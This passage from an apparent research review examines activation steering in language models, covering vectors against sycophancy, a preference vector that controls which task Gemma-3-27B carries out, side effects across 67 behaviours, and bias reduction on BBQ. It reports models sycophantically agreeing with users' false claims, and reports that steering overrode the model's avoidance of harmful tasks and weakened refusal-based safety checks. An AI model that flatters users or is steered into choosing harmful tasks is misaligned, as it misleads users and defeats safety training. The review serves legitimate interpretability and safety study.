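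Small samples are also a problem when activations have thousands of dimensions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that separates giving in to a user from standing firm. With 52 conversations on 13 questions, a difference of means scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. This objection applies less to the steering vector in the dual-stance study, because that vector changed behaviour in a way that random vectors didn't.

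*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Steering with either vector changes the kind of agreement it targets much more than the other kind.

### How far the result extends

The dual-stance study is by one researcher and covers one model, 37 topics and one method of building the vector. The model was compressed to store each weight in 4 bits, and this rounding may alter its activations. An attempt to repeat the steering on Mistral-7B-Instruct reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a meaningful test of what else the vector changed.

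One test on a larger model found no loss. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, built a CAA vector against sycophancy for Qwen 3 32B and tested the model on eight true claims and eight false ones. The model stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, with and without steering. But with only eight true claims, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, at which the model would still get all eight right one time in 20. The grader, an AI model, also checked whether the reply contained the correct fact, not whether it agreed with the user, so a reply that opened with "I must respectfully disagree" and then confirmed the user's claim could have passed.

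Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a related trade-off in much newer models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, then had either the user or a source described as trustworthy suggest a different answer. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus was also much less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's suggestion, doing so 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

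Within individual models, prompts against sycophancy also lowered both rates together, as did steering vectors in two open models. The drops in the two rates had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

The steering vector did especially badly on Llama-3.1-8B. On questions worded like the training examples, the share of answers the model abandoned under pressure from the user fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector changed both measures little. Shapira and colleagues used steering as a comparison for their own method, so a more carefully tuned vector might have done better.

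Their own method set to zero the 1,000 weights most responsible for sycophantic answers, out of billions in each model. The models kept their general knowledge but also became less responsive to good information. When a reliable source gave Llama the right answer, the edit reduced the resulting shift in log-odds by 53%. When a user gave it a wrong answer, the edit reduced the shift by only 35%, so it weakened the useful response more than the harmful one. In Qwen, the edit weakened the harmful response more, by 42% compared with 25% for the useful one.

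Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. This complicates the idea that the model agrees because the user holds the view. In their tests, models agreed with false claims from apparent experts even more often than with those from users, and they agreed with users just as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Users still had some special influence, since the same unsupported claim swayed models less when it came from a neutral third party.

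Reduced openness to evidence can't fully explain the dual-stance results, though. Llama rejected the flat-Earth claim every time, so it didn't need to rely on the user to agree that the Earth is round. A general push toward disagreement explains the loss of that agreement more directly.

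## A vector that decides which task a model chooses

The vectors against sycophancy pushed the model toward disagreement, whatever claim it was answering. A researcher can also steer a choice between two options by adding a vector to the words that describe one and subtracting it from the words that describe the other. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, and gained almost complete control over which of two tasks the model carried out.

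### From choices to a vector

The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, says the prompt told the model to begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete that task.

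From these choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that places all the tasks on one scale:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 in the task's favor gives 0.84, and a difference of 2 gives 0.98. The method doesn't require comparing every pair of tasks. The earlier report covered 10,000 tasks, which form about 50 million possible pairs, with about 15 comparisons per task.

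Next, the researchers trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations:

predicted utility = w·x + b

The vector x is the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000. Its predictions for these unseen tasks had a correlation of about 0.867 with the measured utilities, which means it explained about 75% of the variation. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data, the correlation on that topic was still about 0.834, or about 70% of the variation. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-analysis model did worse, so the content of the tasks alone probably doesn't explain the first probe's accuracy.

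Adding the weights w to x raises the predicted utility, so w also serves as a steering vector, which the researchers call the preference vector. They trained the probe on prompts that contained a single task and did not mention "Task A" or "Task B", so training could not have built a preference for either label into the vector.

### Steering the options instead of the answer

A hypothetical example shows why it matters where the vector is added. Suppose the probe predicts a utility of 1 for task A and 2 for task B, the model chooses the task with the higher utility, and adding the vector to a task raises its utility by 1.5.

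| Steering | Task A | Task B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Added to both tasks | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Added to A only | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Added to A, subtracted from B | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |

Pushing the whole prompt along the vector raises both tasks' utilities and leaves the choice unchanged. Pushing the two tasks in opposite directions changes the difference between their utilities by twice the size of the push.

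Gilg and colleagues steered the model at layer 23 on 150 pairs of tasks. A multiplier of 0.06 adds a vector 6% as long as the average residual-stream vector at that layer. The model's chance of choosing a given task went from about 0.01 at −0.06 to about 0.99 at +0.06. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

The 0.01 and the 0.99 are the same result, because pushing task A down and task B up is the same as favouring B. The researchers favoured each task in turn, so about half of the pushes were toward the task the model would have chosen anyway. Even if all the failures were in the other half, the vector reversed about 98% of the choices in that half. They also ran every pair in both orders, so the vector can't just be pushing the model toward the first task or the word "A".

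Another experiment suggests that the steering takes effect before the model chooses. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying them at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying them at a single layer worked more than half the time in layers 28 to 34 and almost never from layer 35 on. Steering the words of the tasks worked best in layers 17 to 26. The vector therefore seems to change how the model processes the options, and later layers turn the result into a choice.

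Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop the model from ever choosing it, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase. When at least one task was harmful, adding and subtracting had effects of roughly equal size.

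Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result with a different method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They built vectors from short stories about characters feeling particular emotions, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, steering on the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal ratings, the steered one would have a 77% chance of being chosen with the "blissful" vector and a 15% chance with the "hostile" one.

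### Limits on the control

The researchers chose layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs and multipliers up to 0.05. They extended the range to 0.06 only after seeing the results on the 150 pairs and checking that the model's text stayed coherent, so the 0.01 and 0.99 come from an exploratory analysis. The two sets also had two pairs in common, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the first set. This probably made little difference to such a large effect. In a comparison with another model, apparently at a multiplier of 0.05, the researchers reported a change of 0.94 in Gemma's probability, slightly less than the 0.98 at 0.06.

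The choice of layer matters much more. The earlier report took its vector from layer 31, outside the range where steering later worked best. With that vector, the same kind of steering moved the probability by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model's choice varied from run to run.

Results for the other model, Qwen-3.5-122B, suggest that an accurate probe may not yield a vector that steers well. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874 at the layers compared, but the largest change in Qwen's choice probability was 0.06. Much larger multipliers barely increased the effect. The test used only ten pairs, and Qwen sends each token through only some parts of its network, a design that may respond differently to steering.

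The vector is also unnecessary for Gemma's ordinary choices. When the researchers removed its direction from the residual stream, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Deleting this direction therefore wouldn't make the model indifferent between tasks, even though adding it can determine which task the model chooses.

Steering also worked when a prompt told the model to play other characters, or personas. Across six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character, it moved the average chance of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95. The cruel character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's, yet a vector trained only on the assistant could make that character choose helpful tasks. This is good evidence that the vector does more than strengthen the model's obedience to the persona prompt.

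It is less clear how far the personas share one representation. The conference abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described it as "largely shared across personas", while the revised paper claims only that some information transfers. When the researchers retrained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it to act as one, a probe trained on either version predicted almost nothing about the other.

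It is also unclear whether the vector changes how much the model values a task. A reader of the earlier report suggested that it might instead mark text as likely to feature in the answer. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt. If the vector raises a task's value, it should also raise the model's rating of that task when shown alone. In the earlier report, steering on the task's words had no noticeable effect on ratings, though steering at the start of the reply did. That favours the reader's explanation, but the earlier steering also had only a weak effect on choices. Repeating the rating test at layer 23 would be a fairer comparison.

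### What counts as a correct choice

Most of these choices, such as whether to write a story or solve an equation, have no correct answer, so a flip rate can't be converted into a gain or loss of accuracy. Researchers can still measure how much the choices depend on the tasks themselves. At a multiplier of 0.06 the tasks hardly mattered, since about 99% of the choices could be predicted from which task the researchers had favoured.

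Pairs with one harmful and one harmless task come closest to having a gold label. Gemma normally avoids harmful requests, and its developers would presumably call that the right choice. Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked about equally well on these pairs, so it overrode well-founded choices about as easily as matters of taste. Vectors meant to reduce a judge's votes for itself likewise overturned many deserved votes. Steering with the preference vector also changed the model's safety behaviour more generally.

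If we count the harmless task as correct, steering toward the harmful one makes a model that is usually right almost always wrong. Steering toward the harmless task can correct only a few errors, because the model makes few. The cruel character prefers harmful tasks, so steering it toward harmless ones would correct most of its choices.

### True and false statements

Although the researchers trained the probe on choices between tasks, it also gave true statements higher scores than false ones. They tested 500 of each, using only facts the model reliably got right. In Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time. The difference reversed to −1.84 when the prompt told the model it was a compulsive liar. The score therefore seems to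 depend on what the current persona would be inclined to say, not simply on what is true.

If one direction is involved in both preference and truth, steering a preference might also disturb factual judgement. But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) demonstrated this difference with a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They broke the activations into simpler components and changed those that most closely matched the probe's weights. When they also selected components by how active they were, the model's behaviour changed nearly three times as often. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a starker example in a Gemma model, where a linear readout succeeded but steering failed. These results leave open whether Gemma's preference vector would affect factual answers, so someone has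 to steer the model to find out.

The closest evidence comes from a different vector, which Lu, Song and Wang (2025) derived in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. They then added this vector throughout the prompt while the model judged facts.

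Pushing the model against the truth made it less accurate on general-knowledge questions and on the alphabetical order of words. It also changed the reasons the model gave. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found that pushing harder produced more of these false but consistent arguments in all eight models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the self-preference experiments.

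Steering toward the truth made answers more accurate, so the vector seems to change how readily a model endorses a claim without erasing the information stored in it. But when a model starts out mostly right, its accuracy has less room to rise than to fall. For the alphabetical questions, Lu and colleagues steered only models that already got at least 80% correct, so accuracy could rise by at most 20 percentage points.

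These results make it plausible that Gemma's preference vector would also disturb factual judgement, but Lu and colleagues used other models and steered on the whole prompt. A direct test would be to give Gemma-3-27B a true and a false statement as the two options, ask which is true, and steer on the words of both statements as before. If the vector affects only preferences between tasks, the model should keep choosing the true statement.

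### How the readout changes the result

The apparent strength of steering also depends on which output the researcher measures. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, a smaller and older Google model, a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Some prompts described a "pain" that came with choosing 3, and others described a "pleasure" that came with choosing 2. The steering vector was the mean activation on the pleasure prompts minus the mean on the pain prompts.

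They measured the effect as the probability of "2" among all the tokens the model could produce, and as its share when only "2" and "3" are counted. The second measure is calculated in the same way as a judge's preference between two labels. The table shows each measure's correlation with the multiplier, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Where the vector was added | Correlation with probability of "2" among all tokens | Correlation with share of "2" against "3" |
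|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.198 | 0.938 |
| Attention head 2, layer 14 | −0.228 | 0.877 |
| Attention head 3, layer 14 | 0.294 | 0.620 |
| All attention heads, layer 14 | −0.149 | 0.693 |

Steering the residual stream seems to have little effect by the first measure but a very regular effect by the second. For attention head 2, the correlations under the two measures have opposite signs. The measures can disagree because steering also changes the probability of other tokens. Suppose "2" starts at 0.60 and "3" at 0.20, and steering lowers them to 0.54 and 0.06. The probability of "2" has fallen, but its share of the two tokens' combined probability has risen from 0.75 to 0.90.

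The second measure better shows which of two options a model favours, but it can hide damage. If steering made both digits very unlikely and the model mostly wrote nonsense, the share could still look normal. The measure also leaves out "1", which was a valid answer in this game. Gilg and colleagues similarly count only the cases in which the model chose a task, but they checked refusals separately and found that the rate stayed close to normal, so the omission matters little there.

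The pleasure-minus-pain vector had a consistent but weak effect on the choice, since a correlation can be high even when the effect is small. At layer 15, the average log-odds of "2" against "3" were 1.25 without steering, which corresponds to a share of about 0.78 for "2". The strongest push in each direction moved the log-odds to 2.19 (a share of about 0.90) and −0.31 (about 0.42). As a check, Bianco and Shiller tried a vector designed to raise "2" and lower "3" directly. At the same strengths, it moved the log-odds by about 50 in one direction and 59 in the other.

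## Side effects measured across 67 behaviours

The experiments on self-preference, sycophancy and task choice each measured only a few outcomes, so they could easily have missed changes elsewhere. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward and away from dozens of behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy and refusal. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The researchers also predicted side effects without steering the model, and got the direction right for about seven in ten of those they expected to be largest.

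### One entry in the matrix

The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, the researchers applied CAA to about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added the resulting vector at one middle layer, at every token position. They counted a vector as valid only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. Behaviours whose vectors failed this test stayed in the study as possible side effects of the valid vectors.

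A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it; a model asked for a poem, for example, has no reason to add unit tests. The researchers therefore used six kinds of prompt: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They used 16 prompts of each kind and collected four answers to each prompt at each of five multipliers, which gave 1,920 answers per vector, or about 128,000 per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, graded each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

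The range of multipliers varied by vector. For each vector, the researchers used the widest range at which the text stayed coherent, so incoherent text shouldn't account for many of the side effects.

An invented example shows how they computed one effect. Suppose they steer the model for thoroughness and grade its answers to one prompt on uncertainty disclosure, which means telling the user how sure the model is.

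| Multiplier | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for uncertainty disclosure | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 12 points per unit of multiplier. Because the multipliers average zero, the slope is the sum of each multiplier times its score (0.012) divided by the sum of the squared multipliers (0.001). If a second prompt has a slope of 4, the average slope is 8. In the study, the average over all 96 prompts is one entry in the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying the entry by the width of the multiplier range gives the total change in score, which in this example is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 points.

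To decide which entries were real, the researchers compared each average slope with how much the slopes varied between prompts. They then corrected for the thousands of comparisons, so that no more than about 5% of the effects they counted should be false alarms.

### Many side effects, few patterns

About 33% of the tested pairs had a significant effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and in the two larger models the strongest tenth exceeded 0.75 points. These figures leave out the weakest effects because the study could not reliably detect changes below about 0.10 points.

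Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check covered six entries of the matrix, so it is weak evidence for the whole matrix. Rebuilding the matrix separately from each half of the prompts gives better evidence, since the two versions ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in each model's matrix. It runs from behaviours that make an answer more elaborate, such as giving examples and volunteering next steps, to behaviours that make it terse. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward minimal answers, for example, lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points. The pattern can be reproduced by giving each vector one number for how much it makes the model elaborate and each measured behaviour one number for how much it depends on elaboration. Multiplying the two gives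 the vector's predicted effect on that behaviour.

Two results suggest that the pattern in the matrix did not come from a grader that simply gave long answers high marks for everything. The main pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of their variation, and the pattern in the matrix remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that answer length predicted. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects consisted mostly of something other than the pattern in the matrix, and in the Gemma models this was especially true of effects on safety behaviours such as refusal.

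### When A raises B and B lowers A

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Perhaps a thorough answer also covers what is unknown, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of the subject. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this, or 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. When Ong and colleagues retested these pairs with a stricter criterion that required both effects to hold up, all 39 passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

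Such pairs are a problem for a common safety check, which compares two steering vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The check rests on the assumption that adding the vector for a useful behaviour should not affect refusal if its cosine with the refusal vector is near zero.

A two-dimensional toy model illustrates a limitation of the cosine. In this model, the strength of behaviour A is an activation's first coordinate minus twice its second, and the strength of behaviour B is the sum of the two. A's steering vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8).

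| Vector added | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's vector, (1, 0) | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 = +1 |
| B's vector, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 | 0.6 + 0.8 = +1.4 |

Each vector increases its own behaviour, but A's vector also increases B, while B's vector reduces A. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6 in either order, so it gives the same prediction for both effects. Because the effects have opposite signs, that prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. Any other similarity score has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on the order of the vectors either.

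This limitation alone wouldn't make similarity useless. If 18% to 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a perfect similarity score would get the sign wrong for only 9% to 13% of the individual effects. Real scores did much worse. For behaviours left out of the fit, the plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in effects in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions explained at most 23%, but which version was best depended on the model, and identifying it required the matrix that the score was supposed to replace.

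The refusal check also failed. The correlations between a vector's cosine with the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, but a useful check would need a clearly positive correlation. These estimates are imprecise, but they rule out a correlation above about 0.2.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a similar result for a different set of behaviours. Across four models, seven behaviours and seven depths, the cosine correlated with the side effect at 0.29 when both kept their signs, but at only 0.04 when absolute values were used. The cosine was therefore a weak predictor of a side effect's direction and almost no use for predicting its size.

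Part of the problem may be that much of a steering vector has no effect. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, adding a random perpendicular direction to a vector barely changed its effect on formality, politeness or sentiment. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect even if they point in noticeably different directions, because their cosine similarity also depends on the components that have no effect.

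The intuition behind the cosine does sometimes hold. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model toward nervousness also made it somewhat more careless, as expected from the positive correlation between the two traits, and the side effect was 18% as large as the main one. But this test steered only nervousness, so it couldn't have revealed an asymmetry. The overlap between vectors is also hard to remove. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and forcing the trait vectors to be perpendicular made steering substantially weaker.

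### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the measured one differently, so it can predict opposite signs. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

1. The researchers record the activations for each answer at the layer where they would add a vector and at another layer four or five layers later. The grader scores the answer on all 67 behaviours.
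2. For each behaviour, they train a linear probe, r, that predicts its score from the later activations.
3. They fit a matrix, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. This "propagation map" estimates what the layers in between do to a change in the residual stream.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, they pass i's steering vector through the map and apply j's probe:

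forecast = (W·v_i) · r_j

Steering should increase behaviour j if the forecast is positive and reduce it if the forecast is negative. For example, if the vector is (1, 0), the map turns it into (0.5, −1), and the probe is (1, 1), then the forecast is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Applying the probe directly to the original vector would give 1 + 0 = +1, which has the wrong sign if the map is accurate.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a vector's side effects without using measurements of those effects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. The test covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

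| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

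The forecast beats the cosine but remains far below the limit. Most of the error comes from the probes, since replacing the map's estimate with the real change in activations helps little. The probes are trained on ordinary text and may be less accurate on the activations of a steered model. On the full set of 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe did slightly better without the map.

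For the tenth of effects with the largest predicted size, the forecast got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own largest predictions, and its differences from the forecast could be due to chance. A large cosine is therefore some evidence about the direction of a side effect, but a small one doesn't rule out a side effect. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the measured behaviour, while the cosine needs a working steering vector.

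The size of a side effect was harder to predict than its direction. Only about a fifth of the largest effects were among those predicted to be largest. Each behaviour's average response to all the other vectors predicted size better, because some behaviours change readily whatever a researcher steers. A developer can use that average only after somebody has measured how the vectors affect each behaviour in the model.

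Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, had already predicted side effects for another kind of vector, taken from a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features. Statistics computed before steering helped identify the features with fewer side effects, but the most useful statistic differed between the four models, much as the best version of the cosine did.

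### Behaviour is not correctness

None of the 67 scores measures whether an answer or a verdict is right. Thoroughness, for example, measures how much an answer covers, and a thorough answer can be false. The score closest to a test of sycophancy is "user frame resistance", which measures whether the model pushes back when a user's question contains a false premise. It doesn't cover true premises, so the matrix could miss the drop in agreement with facts that was seen when steering against flattery.

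It is also uncertain how well the scores match human judgement. A second model from another family ranked the answers much as the grader did. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the grader's scores, only four behaviours met the standard the team had set for agreement between the two.

A developer may welcome some side effects, such as more examples in the model's answers. *SteeringSafety* (2025) scored side effects on benchmarks where one direction is clearly worse. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger than the beneficial ones.

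Other studies measure accuracy directly. Raj chose each vector's multiplier to keep the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense within 3 percentage points. On new questions from the same benchmarks, 44 of 55 steered settings stayed within that limit. But accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Raj had not used to choose the multipliers. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Still, a vector that barely reduces accuracy on some tasks can evidently reduce it much more on others.

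Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with measures that included knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects, and any steering method that produced more of the wanted behaviour than a well-written prompt also did more damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on six benchmarks fell as steering shifted its activations further along untargeted directions, with correlations below −0.9. Stronger steering would probably both increase these shifts and lower accuracy, so the correlations don't prove that the shifts cause the errors.

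To measure side effects on a judge model, the matrix would need a column for correct verdicts. Each entry is an average over prompts, so corrections and new errors could still cancel out in that column, as they did in Llama's average preference.

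## Steering that kept or raised accuracy

In some studies, steering reduced a bias while accuracy held steady or rose. An average can hide new errors, so the most useful of these studies report results separately for the answers that were right before steering.

### When the stereotyped answer is correct

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains about 58,500 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. One describes a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old who had a meeting the next morning, and asks who forgot about it. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "Cannot be determined", and a model that picks the 62-year-old is probably relying on a stereotype about age. Half of the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the rest are disambiguated by text that supplies the missing information. If the text adds that the 62-year-old forgot, the correct answer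 matches the stereotype.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) explains that the questions come in sets of four. Each set combines the two versions of the text with a negative question (such as who forgot) and a non-negative one (such as who remembered). A model that names the 62-year-old because the text supports that answer resembles a judge that chooses its own summary because that summary is better. A vector that pushes the model away from stereotypes could also overturn the answer the text supports.

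Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Perspectives*, built eight steering vectors from BBQ, one for each kind of bias, and tested them on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for the answer letter, which in one of them marked the less stereotypical answer. For each vector, they used the direction along which the pairs' activations differed most, rather than the average difference. They steered at layers 13 and 14 and tuned the multiplier on separate questions.

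Average accuracy on new BBQ questions rose from 52.1% to 65.0%, a gain of 12.8 percentage points. It rose most with the age vector (40.5% to 67.3%) and least with the religion vector (51.2% to 58.0%). Siddique and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions, so the same overall gain could come from very different changes in accuracy on the two types. The table shows two invented examples, assuming equal numbers of each type in the test.

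| | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 30% | 74% | 52% |
| After steering, both improve | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| After steering, one improves and one gets worse | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The overall score of 65% rules out a model that always answers "Cannot be determined", which would score only 50%. But accuracy on disambiguated questions could still be as low as 30%, slightly worse than guessing among three options. The training pairs give some reason for concern, because the less stereotypical answer is wrong when the text supports the stereotype. Any such questions among the 300 pairs would have pushed the vector away from correct answers.

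The vectors' gains on two other bias tests don't settle the question either, because neither test has correct answers in the same sense. CLEAR-Bias, on which the average gain was 8.3 points, uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and counts non-stereotypical answers. In one question, a venue owner has complained about one of two couples, and the model is asked whether it was the gay or the straight couple, although the text doesn't indicate which. StereoSet combines measures of stereotyping and of how well the model predicts sensible text. The average gain was about 1 point, and the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5.

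Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 50.7% to 46.8%, a net loss of about 8% of the model's correct answers. This was the smallest loss among the four remedies that Siddique and colleagues compared. An instruction to be fair and unbiased lowered accuracy to 34.4%, and fine-tuning on the same BBQ data lowered it to 27.3%.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which also tries to reduce bias without changing the prompt, shows that results for the two kinds of BBQ question can be reported separately. It reports that its two methods reduced bias on ambiguous questions with only a minimal effect on accuracy on disambiguated ones.

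### Steering only when a detector finds bias

A researcher can try to protect correct answers by not steering them. *FairSteer* (2025) applies its vector only when it detects bias in the model's activations, and compares this with applying the vector every time. The table shows accuracy on BBQ with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | Always steered | Steered when bias is detected |
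|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7% | 55.5% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

For Llama-3-8B, constant steering cut the bias score on ambiguous questions from 13.6 to 0.7 but also lowered accuracy by about 9 points. With the detector, the bias score was slightly higher, at 1.5, and accuracy rose by 19 points. (Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B have identical figures for constant steering, down to both bias scores, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

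These accuracies also combine ambiguous and disambiguated questions, but a high total limits how far accuracy on the disambiguated ones could have fallen. If the questions were evenly split, a model with 90.2% overall accuracy must have answered at least 80% of the disambiguated ones correctly.

Steering only the verdicts that a detector flags as biased could raise a judge's accuracy, based on the estimated mix of verdicts in the self-preference experiment. With authorship hidden, about 15 of Llama's verdicts in 100 were biased, 37 were unbiased agreement and 37 were legitimate self-preference. The CAA vector flipped 97%, 23% and 87% of these, respectively. Suppose a detector flagged 80% of the biased verdicts and 10% of the correct ones. Steering the flagged verdicts would correct about 11.6 errors (15 × 0.8 × 0.97), but lose about 0.9 cases of unbiased agreement (37 × 0.1 × 0.23) and 3.2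 of legitimate self-preference (37 × 0.1 × 0.87). Leaving unrecognised merit aside, accuracy would rise from 74% to about 82%, whereas steering every verdict would lower it to below 60%. The gain would disappear if the detector flagged about 29% of the correct verdicts.

Such a detector may be much harder to build for a judge than for BBQ. An ambiguous BBQ question visibly lacks a fact that the disambiguated version includes. A detector for a judge has to determine which summary is better in order to tell an undeserved self-choice from a deserved one, and that is the judge's own task. An alternative is to include correct answers in the training, as Barzdukas and colleagues did with DPO, which flipped only about one in ten correct verdicts.

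### Borrowed characters against flattery

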